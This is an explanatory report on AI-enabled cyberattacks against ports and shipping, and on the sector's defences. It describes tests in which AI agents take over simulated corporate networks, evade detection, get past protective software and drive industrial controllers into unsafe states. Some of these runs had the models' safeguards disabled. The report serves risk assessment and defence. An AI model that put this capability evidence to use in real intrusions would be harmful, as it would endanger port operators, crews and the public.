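The Port of Los Angeles said it blocked more than 120 million attempted cyberattacks in August 2026, or about 3.9 million a day. The port's head, Gene Seroka, told Bloomberg Television that they included intrusion attempts, malware and efforts to collect passwords, according to gCaptain's *Top U.S. Container Port Foiled Around 120 Million Cyberattacks Last Month* (2026). At Corpus Christi the figure is "hundreds if not thousands" a day, the port's chief executive, Kent Britton, said in a Financial Times interview.

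An attempt counts as blocked when a security system refuses it, for example when a firewall turns away a connection, a mail filter discards a message, or a login page rejects a password. Many attempts come from programs that try every internet address they can find, so the person running one may not know that it is reaching a port's systems. One person with a cheap program can produce millions of blocked attempts.

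The number of attempted attacks a port reports depends heavily on what it counts. If a program guesses 200 passwords for each of 500 staff accounts, the port can record 100,000 attempts by counting guesses, 500 by counting accounts, or one by counting the program. Los Angeles reports several thousand times as many attempts as a port that sees a thousand a day. Los Angeles is a bigger target, but probably not several thousand times bigger, so the two ports are very likely counting different things.

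Blocked attempts are also the ones that failed, and Seroka said of attackers, "All they have to do is to get it right one time." At the August rate, Los Angeles alone would block about 1.4 billion attempts a year, while the Coast Guard responded to 42 incidents in the whole American maritime sector in 2025. The danger to a port depends on the few attempts that its systems don't recognise and so don't count, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password, who looks like an employee.

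Constantin reported that the August count was nearly twice the port's monthly average in 2023. That is growth of roughly a quarter a year, but two figures aren't enough to tell whether the number climbed steadily or jumped in the summer when ARTEX appeared. AI could have contributed, since the NCSC describes the new attack programs as exhaustive and noisy, which would raise such counts. Ordinary automation or a change in the port's equipment would do the same. Britton did mention AI, but as a worry about the future: "With AI, it'll only get more complicated."

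Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by its behaviour. The FBI says agents decide quickly, change a failed request almost at once and use passwords they have just discovered. Investigators can see this only by following one intruder's actions in sequence, and monthly totals don't include that detail.

In November 2026, people connected several American outages to the FBI's ARTEX notice because they happened within days of it. The outages affected Microsoft's office software, air traffic and several banks, and a post about the notice by the FBI's Dallas office drew more than 5 million views. According to Stanton, officials traced the air traffic stoppage to faulty networking equipment, and Microsoft attributed its outage to a technical fault. No evidence has linked any of the outages to ARTEX.

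### Why no maritime case is confirmed

| Evidence | Grade | Why it ranks no higher |
|---|---|---|
| No published case | AI use confirmed against a maritime target | |
| The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed | Confirmed against other targets | No port or shipping company among the named targets |
| ARTEX intrusions | Confirmed against other targets | The FBI's list of sectors doesn't include transport |
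| Attacks described by the NCSC and CISA, and in the FBI's December warning | Confirmed against other targets | The agencies didn't identify a maritime victim |
| AI-written phishing aimed at ships' crews | Asserted | Nobody has published a count from shipping companies |
| Cydome's 48-hour figure | Asserted | No maritime data shown |
| CYTUR's forecast of independent AI attacks | Asserted | Rests on one case outside the sector |
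| The Coast Guard article's 97 per cent | Asserted | No source, and probably a misquotation |
| Blocked attempts at Los Angeles and Corpus Christi | Rose at the same time | The counts don't show what made the attempts |
| Incident totals from CYTUR and the Coast Guard | Rose at the same time | Neither total separates attacks that used AI |
| Fake executive emails at Corpus Christi and the $50,000 fraud | Rose at the same time | Nobody has said that AI wrote them |
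| North Carolina Ports and the tankers, August 2026 | Rose at the same time | The authorities haven't said how the intruders got in |

The North Carolina attack happened on 4 August 2026, about when criminals began using ARTEX, which had been public for weeks at most. Investigators could settle whether AI was used if they found traces of ARTEX on the port's servers, or found that the intruder had used an ordinary stolen password. The port authority has not published any such finding. Until victims disclose how intruders got in, outsiders can't assess whether AI helped.

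AI companies, victims and police could each confirm that an attack used AI, but the evidence available to each is limited. An AI company can detect misuse of its own service, as Anthropic did, but not of a model that attackers download and run themselves. Victims and the investigators they hire can find an AI agent's traces on a network, but an email written by AI looks much like one written by a fluent person. Ransomware can also destroy the logs, as it did at Nagoya. Police sometimes seize an attacker's computers, but usually long after the attack.

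The lack of a confirmed case is therefore not reassuring. Shipping companies use the same email, cloud services and suppliers as the organisations that attackers have already targeted with AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that criminals are sparing them. Some have probably already received AI-written phishing. It is less certain that an AI agent has carried out an intrusion at a port or shipping company, and there is no public evidence that one has reached a crane or a ship's engine. Researchers have tested agents against industrial equipment in laboratories, but those tests don't show what attackers have done.

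For a port's defenders, whether an intruder used AI matters less than how fast the intruder moves. The NCSC found AI-assisted attackers exploiting known weaknesses, so existing fixes still work. But if an intruder can gain high-level access within three hours, an attack that starts at midnight can be well advanced before office staff arrive. DP World Australia limited its 2023 intrusion because people noticed suspicious traffic and cut the connection. The FBI now recommends that systems automatically isolate an affected machine and cancel stolen passwords, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

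## What can AI agents do against industrial networks in tests?

AI agents can now take over a simulated company network without human help, and in at least one laboratory they have moved real industrial equipment. There appears to be no public test of an AI agent against a port or a ship. The nearest evidence comes from simulated offices, industrial laboratories and a trial with human volunteers. In most of these tests nobody was defending the network, so the results mainly show what an agent can do against an undefended one.

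Tests on office networks matter to ports because cyberattacks stopped Nagoya's terminals and many of Maersk's with no sign of damage to the cranes. Tests on industrial controllers are relevant to the rarer case in which an intruder reaches the machinery.

The closest maritime exercise was for people rather than AI agents. *Maritime cyber attack simulation tests Ireland's defences* (Kitson, 2026) describes a simulated cyberattack on a port and a ship, which Munster Technological University in Cork staged on 9 October 2026 for members of the Irish Naval Service and the Defence Forces, researchers and students. Researchers could run an AI agent in a similar simulation, but there seem to be no published results of such a test.

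### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Most of the published trend comes from tests on two of its cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and an agent has to complete 32 steps to take it over. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. Both are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to the network.

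The steps come in sequence, so the number completed shows how far an agent got before it stalled or used up its budget. AISI sets the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8.

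Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved results, by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. This required no extra skill from the person running the agent. The best single run reached step 22 of 32.

Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for the steps the agent completed in that run and 14 hours for the whole range, so the last ten steps would take more than half of the time. The human estimate is uncertain, as AISI has since put the whole range at about 20 hours.

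Agents did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. Still, these models were the first to complete any of its steps reliably.

Three months after that February cut-off, a model had finished both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

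The earlier checkpoint had the same name but hadn't finished Cooling Tower. A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model with one budget, so a port that reads in April that a model failed can't assume it would still fail in May.

AISI also gives models shorter tasks and rates each one by how long it takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the set is now too easy to measure how good the best models are. The measure was already imprecise, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and many of the human times are estimates.

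### Zero Energy

AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that its designers planted for an agent to find, and its security controls are stronger.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved it with more time or different instructions.

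GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The better-known figure of five hours, from the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, was for the fastest run, which cost about $50. These sums are trivial for a criminal gang, but the run times matter to defenders, because a security team watching the network during the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would have had most of a day to notice something.

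Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but nobody to investigate alarms. Other conditions also favoured the agents. A mistake in the set-up gave them more internal access than AISI intended, the software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had switched off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

Other conditions made the task harder than a real intrusion. The agents had no internet access and no human to steer them. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, all of which can give an intruder a way in. A port would probably have all three. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

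AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the agents didn't face the refusals and filters that a customer would. The test measures the models' abilities, and its results support OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra at its top level of cyber risk, but it doesn't show what someone with an ordinary account could get the model to do. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want fuller access, Thesis9 reports.

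### How little ten runs settle

AISI ran ten attempts per model on the two earlier ranges, which is too few to give a precise success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed exactly three times in ten attempts only about 27 per cent of the time.

Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 per cent to 65 per cent. At 7 per cent, an agent would get three or more successes in about one in 40 batches of ten. At 65 per cent, it would get three or fewer about as rarely. At rates outside that range, such results would be rarer than the usual statistical cut-off allows.

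| Model | Range | Solved | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The table is not good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. Even if both models had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their success totals would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. Estimating a success rate near 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 attempts.

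Small samples can show that a task is possible. No model had completed Cooling Tower before May 2026, and a single success would have been enough to show that a model could. The Zero Energy results are also clear enough to distinguish the two Astra models from one that never succeeded, though a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts could still have a true failure rate of one in four.

The importance of the exact success rate depends on whether anybody notices the failed attempts. An intruder who can try ten times unnoticed will get in at least once 97 per cent of the time if each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, and about half the time if the chance is 7 per cent. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm that somebody answers, the intruder may get only one try.

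### Getting in and staying hidden

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai built a public benchmark that includes some defences. They tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found and exploited 16.1 per cent of the flaws in the web applications and completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the company networks. With more specific hints, these figures rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent.

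These numbers measure something different from Zero Energy's, so they are less reassuring than they look beside it. The web score of 16.1 per cent means about 18 of 110 flaws, and a real intruder may need only one. GPT-5.5 is also older than the two Astra models.

The defences in AgentCyberRange caught some of the agents' activity. Agents set off decoys, left warning signs and behaved inconsistently when Liu and colleagues repeated a run. The agents also got past some protective software. A port with decoys and someone watching them would have had useful warnings of attacks, at least by the agents of mid-2026.

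Newer models have improved faster at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required it to avoid detection, it scored 52 per cent, up from 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI found that the same model beat a network that AISI describes as its hardest. Each organisation has its own definition of hardened, and AISI's agents had that accidental head start. Both results are consistent with a model that can defeat good ordinary security but not the best security, which few ports are likely to have.

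### Real controllers and simulated processes

In October 2026 the American consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of AI models on industrial equipment in its isolated laboratory. The models met every objective across eight scenarios and reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They didn't know the systems beforehand, worked around obstacles, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

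The 16 minutes began after the network's outer boundary had been breached, so the figure excludes the time needed to break in. The summary of Daws (2026), *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, also applies the figure to manipulating the equipment. Townsend's narrower wording, which covers only reaching the control network, is safer to quote.

Booz Allen ran the test in its own laboratory and gains if customers find the result alarming. In July 2026 it put an AI product for detecting cyber threats on general sale (Edwards, 2026, *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite*), a month after announcing a partnership with OpenAI to supply AI for national security work (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). This conflict of interest does not make the result wrong. The result is also imprecise, because eight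 successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63 per cent, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of industrial networks.

An academic test from August 2026 has more detail and a lower success rate. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connected AI agents to four commercial controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. The controllers were real, but the tanks and heaters they controlled were simulated so that nothing could break. Each agent started with a network connection to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal. To succeed, it had to hold the process in an unsafe state for 30 seconds, using at most 100 actions and one hour.

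The experiment tested five models on every combination of four controllers and four processes, three times each, for a total of 240 runs. Agents reached the goal in 75 runs, or 31 per cent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in 37 of 192, about 19 per cent. Refusals counted as failures, so safeguards may explain some of the lower scores.

Most failed runs ended at one of two points. In 98 runs the agent never read any valid data from the controller. In another 62 it changed a setting that affected the process but couldn't hold the process in the unsafe state long enough. Agents did better when Zhou and colleagues let them see more readings from the process, so operators have a reason to keep access to monitoring data separate from permission to change settings.

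GPT-5.5's scores depended heavily on where the test started. It completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and about a third of AgentCyberRange's network tasks, but succeeded in 79 per cent of runs on the controllers. The company networks require a long chain of steps in which one failure can end the run, while the controller test starts almost at the end of such a chain. Separating office and industrial networks therefore gives a good deal of protection, since an agent that gets across may find the rest easier.

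The Spanish company Alias Robotics entered its AI agent against human teams in an industrial-security contest in 2025. The company reports that the agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth, while the three best human teams each solved 33. The agent led briefly about seven hours in, and it reached 10,000 points 37 per cent faster than the five best human teams did on average. The company paused it after 24 hours. Alias Robotics sells security services, so it had reason to present the result well. The contest tested incident response, which is defenders' work, and the same speed would help a port that used such an agent to defend itself.

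### People with and without AI

AISI also commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants three attack exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, and randomly assigned half to work with AI models and half to work without them.

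AI access made little measurable difference. Nearly everybody failed the harder exercises, with or without it. On the easiest one, the share of participants who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among the technically trained. Novices who finished were also 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference, like most of the others, was not statistically significant.

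The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. With about 78 people in each half and a finishing rate near 50 per cent, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 16 points between the halves. The novice groups were smaller, so chance could produce an even bigger gap between them. An 18-point rise might be luck or a real and important effect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that AI gives no help.

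Novices gained most on the opening questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave novices some basic knowledge, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every stage. Safeguards also slowed people down. The AI refused requests from half of the participants who had it, and 40 per cent of that group had to ask at least three more times.

The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the first model to complete The Last Ones. The help available now is probably greater, because a novice who couldn't follow a chatbot's instructions can give an agent a goal and let it work. This is an inference, since AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

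### How soon anyone can download the same skills

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of known release dates. The lag behind the best closed models was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

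How far open models lag depends on the kind of task. On short, separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it got no further than Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks but did worse than a weaker model on the range. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Still, the range is a long task, as an intrusion is, and the open models lagged further on it.

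Lower prices partly offset the lag. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. If nobody is watching the network, an attacker can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts.

If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model as capable as the first version of Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November 2026. An open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would follow between March and June 2027. AISI warns against using its figures this way, because open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring. The dates are best used as a planning assumption for defenders, who lose little if open models arrive later.

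### What a port or ship would add

At a port or on a ship, agents would meet equipment that these tests didn't include. For *Salty Seagull* (2025), researchers set up a decoy of a ship's network, watched what real intruders did with it, and concluded that getting into the inner workings of such a network takes specific knowledge. *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025), a study of mariners, points out that equipment also differs from ship to ship and port to port. Success against one crane or engine would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could attack another.

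Unfamiliar equipment probably slows an AI agent less than it slows a person. In the controller experiment, agents read data from two of the four controllers in 118 of 120 runs, but from the other two in only 24 of 120. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all four, although its score fell from 12 out of 12 on the easiest to 6 out of 12 on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues concluded that obscure equipment delays an agent but isn't a lasting defence, because the agent can work out much of what it doesn't know by trying things and reading the replies.

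None of these tests covers a complete attack, from outside the network to a moving machine. AISI's agents started inside or partly inside the network, Booz Allen's started at a broken boundary, and Zhou and colleagues' started at the controller. Multiplying the success rates would not give the chance of a complete attack, because the tests used different models and networks, and a real intruder would also have to cross from one network to the next.

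The largest omission from these tests is human defenders who can disconnect an intruder, as DP World Australia's staff did in 2023. AISI's two earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had only automatic protection. The omission matters less for a port with nobody on watch at night, because its network would resemble Zero Energy for several hours at a time and may have weaker controls.

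Machines also have safety interlocks, which stop equipment when continuing would be dangerous. Each process in the controller experiment had interlocks in the controller's own program, but agents still held the process in an unsafe state in 75 runs. Where an accident would be serious, Zhou and colleagues recommend a separate safety system that the agent can't alter, but they didn't test one. The experiment provides no evidence that an agent could defeat such a system, or that every crane and ship has one.

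An unsafe state that lasts 30 seconds counts as a success in a benchmark, but a ship's engineers may notice it and take over by hand. In 115 of the 240 controller runs, the agent held the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds, and in 40 of those the state never lasted 30 seconds. An operator might have stepped in during that time, but Zhou and colleagues included no operators and didn't measure how long a response would take.

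## How well defended is the sector?

The sector is unevenly defended. Some large ports have had their own cybersecurity staff for a decade, while some small operators have none. The best evidence of the sector's weaknesses comes from simulated attacks that operators requested. In 2025, US Coast Guard teams running these tests got into operators' systems with a simple phishing email 53 per cent of the time. Nobody has tested a representative sample of ports or ships, so the published figures describe only the organisations that agreed to a test or answered a survey.

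### Break-ins by invitation

The Coast Guard's cyber protection teams attack an operator's network with permission and then explain how they got in. They also search networks for hidden intruders and help after real attacks. The Coast Guard reports on their work each year, and published its report for 2025 in June 2026. In 2025 the teams cracked 4,605 passwords, according to Murray, recovering them from the scrambled copies that computers store. Only 28 belonged to privileged or service accounts, which can often control many machines, but an intruder may need only one.

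The published summaries don't give the number of attempts on which the 53 per cent is based. Sivesind reports 42 operations for the year, but Matthews gives 42 as the number of reported incidents. No whole number of successes out of 42 comes to 53 per cent, so the percentage must be based on a different number. The smallest number of attempts that fits is 15, with 8 successes. If there were only 15 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 79 per cent. Even at 27 per cent, a basic trick would work against about one operator in four.

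In 2025 the teams also ran their first missions dedicated to the terminal operating system (TOS). Sivesind reports that they repeatedly found software that its maker no longer supported and poor separation between the TOS and ordinary office traffic. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (2026) concludes that a TOS is only as secure as its configuration. This puts much of the responsibility on the terminal, since customers can configure the same product well or badly.

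It is hard to tell whether defences are improving. The previous year's report found that "baseline cybersecurity posture has improved", according to Johnson's *Coast Guard calls for better OT security*, but it also recorded a 71 per cent rise in attacks using stolen or compromised credentials. The 2024 edition of U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment* was the first to discuss cloud services and Chinese-made cranes in detail, and the 2025 edition added terminal systems and AI defences. If the teams test different systems each year, a change in their success rate may reflect the choice of systems more than a change in the sector's defences.

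Attackers are also using phishing, as the testers did. *Awareness for Increased Phishing* (U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command, March 2026) warned the industry that phishing had become more common and more sophisticated. Matthews reports that in one attack, nine employees of a maritime organisation entered their login details after clicking a malicious link, and the intruders used their accounts to send thousands of fraudulent emails to customers.

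### Who asks for a test

The protection teams visit only operators that request them. Between January 2021 and September 2024 they carried out 60 assessments, 21 searches for hidden intruders and 9 responses to incidents, according to *Additional Efforts Needed to Address Cybersecurity Risks to the Maritime Transportation System* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies for Congress. The United States has about 3,500 marine terminals, according to WorkBoat's *Coast Guard releases 2024 maritime cyber trends report*. At 16 assessments a year, the teams would need more than 200 years to assess each terminal once, and some of the 60 assessments covered ferry operators and a bridge authority.

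The help is free, but some operators told GAO they decline it because they are wary of letting a regulator into their networks or of accepting help that goes beyond what the rules require. Coast Guard officials added that some prefer a private firm and others don't want to spend much on improving their equipment. The teams had done no assessments in the river port of Paducah, Kentucky, where local officials and industry members thought a company running a small vessel with simple systems was unlikely to be attacked.

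Operators that volunteer for testing could be better or worse defended than the rest. A company that volunteers probably takes security seriously, but it may also have just had a scare. Those that decline include companies with good private testers and companies that don't want to pay for repairs. On balance, those that don't volunteer are probably weaker, because the smallest firms are the least likely to ask for a test and the least able to hire a private tester.

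Private tests also show how well phishing works. Marlink, which sells satellite links and cybersecurity to ships and remote sites, drew on more than 200 assessments for a report covered in MarineLink's *Evolving Cyber Risk Driven by User Credentials and Human Error* (2026). In its simulated phishing attacks, 20 per cent of users clicked the link, 11 per cent gave away login details and 11 per cent reported the message. The sample includes sites on land, and Marlink has a commercial interest in the results.

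A rate of 11 per cent per person is enough to produce a result like the Coast Guard's. If each recipient acts independently, an email to seven people has a 56 per cent chance of yielding at least one password, and an email to 20 has a 90 per cent chance. Even if training halved the individual rate, the email to 20 would still work about two times in three. The same calculation applies to the 11 per cent who report the message, so a sizeable company that loses a password will usually get a warning too. The damage depends on whether somebody reads the warning and cancels the password quickly.

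### What inspectors can see

Coast Guard inspectors see much more of the sector than the protection teams do, because they visit every regulated facility twice a year. They check the facility's security plan, ask questions and look for visible problems, such as a password on display, but they don't test the facility's networks. Most of them aren't cybersecurity experts. GAO counted 428 facility inspectors and 888 vessel inspectors, compared with 55 posts for the civilian cybersecurity specialists who advise them and the industry.

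The inspectors' findings are also hard to use. GAO read 157 public records of problems found on ships and judged that 31 probably concerned cybersecurity. None of the 31 had the label that the Coast Guard tells inspectors to put on such records, so a search for the label would have missed them all.

GAO found similar problems in the service's list of cyber incidents from 2019 to 2024 and judged it too unreliable for counting them. Twenty-one entries named a flaw in email servers with no record of whether anyone had exploited it, and another was labelled a "non-incident". This is another reason not to read much into the 17 per cent rise in reported incidents.

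GAO made five recommendations, and the Coast Guard's parent department agreed with all of them. The table gives their status in GAO's published updates.

| What GAO asked the Coast Guard to do | Status | Coast Guard's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accurate records of cyber incidents | Partly addressed | None given |
| Make inspection findings on cybersecurity easy to retrieve | Open | May 2026 |
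| Complete its strategy, including a full assessment of the risks | Open | August 2026 |
| Work out which skills its staff will need and which they lack | Open | December 2025 |
| Train staff or otherwise fill the gaps | Open | October 2026 |

All the target dates have passed, but the updates cover work only up to September 2025, so the Coast Guard may have finished more since. The missing risk assessment matters most. Coast Guard officials told GAO that they knew of no comprehensive federal assessment of attacks on ships' operational technology (OT) or on the satellite positioning that shipping uses, so the agency in charge of protecting American shipping had no official estimate of how likely such attacks were.

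### What the industry thinks of itself

People in the industry rate their defences higher than the test results suggest. DNV, whose ShipManager software was attacked by criminals in 2023, surveyed almost 500 maritime professionals for its 2024/25 report on cyber risk. According to DNV's *Tackling a growing cybersecurity threat in an increasingly connected industry*, 85 per cent said their organisation had a good cybersecurity posture, but 76 per cent said its training was not advanced enough to protect against sophisticated threats, so at least 61 per cent must have said both.

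The two answers don't quite contradict each other, since a company can have good equipment and poor training. DNV's Svante Einarsson is less generous, saying maritime organisations are "not as ready to detect or handle a cyber incident" in operational technology as they might think. DNV sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits if customers doubt their readiness. The Coast Guard's results still give his view some support, because most of the operators that fell for phishing had presumably not expected to.

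Another DNV finding needs more caution. About 31 per cent of respondents reported at least one attack in the year to October 2024, up from 17 per cent over the previous five years. Unless attackers kept returning to the same companies, 17 per cent over five years is about 4 per cent a year, which would imply an eightfold rise. A rise that steep is unlikely, since even the much-quoted count by the South Korean firm CYTUR only doubled in a year. People remember last year's attacks better than those of four years ago, and companies have become better at detecting attacks.

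*NIS360 2024*, published in March 2025 by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, compared the maturity of each critical sector's cybersecurity with how much Europe depends on that sector. It placed maritime transport in a "risk zone", along with sectors such as health and gas, because its maturity lagged behind its importance. It also found that maritime transport still had difficulty with OT. ENISA relied partly on companies' assessments of themselves, so the sector's score may be too high if maritime companies are as confident as DNV's respondents.

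Surveys of managers ashore reveal little about ships at sea. *A Sea of Cyber Threats*, a study led from Georgia Tech, is based on interviews with 21 ship's officers or their military equivalents, some of whom had experienced satellite spoofing or ransomware. The researchers concluded that the officers' training was poorly suited to ships, that crews lacked good ways to detect and respond to an attack, and that their understanding of cybersecurity had severe gaps.

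The interviews help explain the gaps. A power company usually has separate teams for its office computers and its industrial controls, but a ship's officers often look after both and may have no specialist ashore to help them in real time. They work long hours, and on a large ship hundreds of people may have legitimate access to important systems, including lightly vetted contractors.

Twenty-one people are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited eleven of them through personal contacts and eight through the shipping news site gCaptain. Officers who volunteer an unpaid hour or so to discuss cybersecurity probably care about it more than most, so the average officer may well know less.

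Consultants and port managers mostly agree with the measurements. Austin Reid of ABS Consulting told King that many operators concentrate on keeping intruders out and haven't planned properly for system failures. Yannick Herrebaut of the Port of Antwerp-Bruges expects attacks to succeed more often as defence gets more expensive, because not every company will be able to keep up. *Protecting America's Critical Infrastructure*, an article on the Texas Gulf coast, is more hopeful about regulated facilities. It describes them as steadily improving, though attackers can still get in through their suppliers. That fits the 2017 attack on Maersk, in which the malware came in through a tax program.

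### Why known weaknesses last

Most of the weaknesses that testers find are ordinary. American officials worried for years that cranes from one Chinese manufacturer might contain hidden dangers, and Coast Guard teams examined more than 90 of them. According to GAO, the teams found no vulnerabilities unique to foreign cranes, only problems also found in other industrial equipment, such as poor password rules and missing software updates. Engineers know how to fix these problems, but it is harder to explain why they persist.

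Age is one reason. A crane or a ship's engine can work for decades, while software makers usually support a version of their product for about ten years and then stop issuing fixes. Replacing the computer may also mean replacing the program that runs the machine and getting the manufacturer's approval. Pete Rucinski, the British consultant, told King that many older industrial systems can't be updated at all. GAO adds that designers built much of this equipment without security in mind, when few people expected it to be connected to an office network.

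Even supported equipment often has to wait for updates. Engineers usually have to take an industrial controller out of service to update it, and a port earns nothing from an idle crane. Ships are also hard to update at sea, because their engineers won't want to restart the engine controls in mid-ocean and the vendor's technician can come aboard only in port. A container ship may stay in port for only a day or so, when the crew is already busy, and if the update isn't done then, it has to wait until the next port call.

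Some owners don't know what equipment they have. Marlink's assessors found that 30 to 40 per cent of OT equipment was unknown or unmanaged. Owners don't update devices missing from their inventory or notice when those devices behave oddly. Rucinski calls making a simple map of all connected equipment one of the most powerful low-cost steps a port can take.

Responsibility for a ship is spread over several companies. One may own it, a second manage it and a third supply the crew, while equipment makers maintain the engine and the bridge displays under separate contracts. If the maker of the engine controls publishes an important update, the crew can't install it without the maker, the manager won't order a visit from the maker without a budget, and the owner who sets the budget may never have heard of the update. Each can reasonably believe that somebody else is dealing with it. In DNV's survey,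 only 53 per cent of respondents were confident that their organisation could show full visibility of its supply chain.

Ports have a similar problem with their tenants. Chris Wolski, the maritime security consultant, points out that stevedoring companies may have access to a system the port owns, so an intruder can get into a well-protected port through a badly protected stevedore. The port can make its own staff follow its rules but has to negotiate with a tenant.

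Small operators have fewer people to handle cybersecurity. GAO reports that inspectors at some small facilities can interview only the safety officer because there is no cybersecurity officer. A firm like that is too small to keep a specialist busy, and covering all 168 hours of the week would take more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and sickness. The government is short of staff too. By 2023 the Coast Guard had only about 200 cyber staff for the whole sector, and GAO found that it had not fully worked out what skills they needed.

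### Three ports

The Port of Los Angeles, America's busiest container port, is an example of what a well-funded port can do. It opened a cybersecurity operations centre with a dedicated team in 2014, and in 2015 it was certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that an organisation identifies its risks and deals with them systematically, but they don't try to break into its network, so a certificate is better evidence of good security management than of a strong network.

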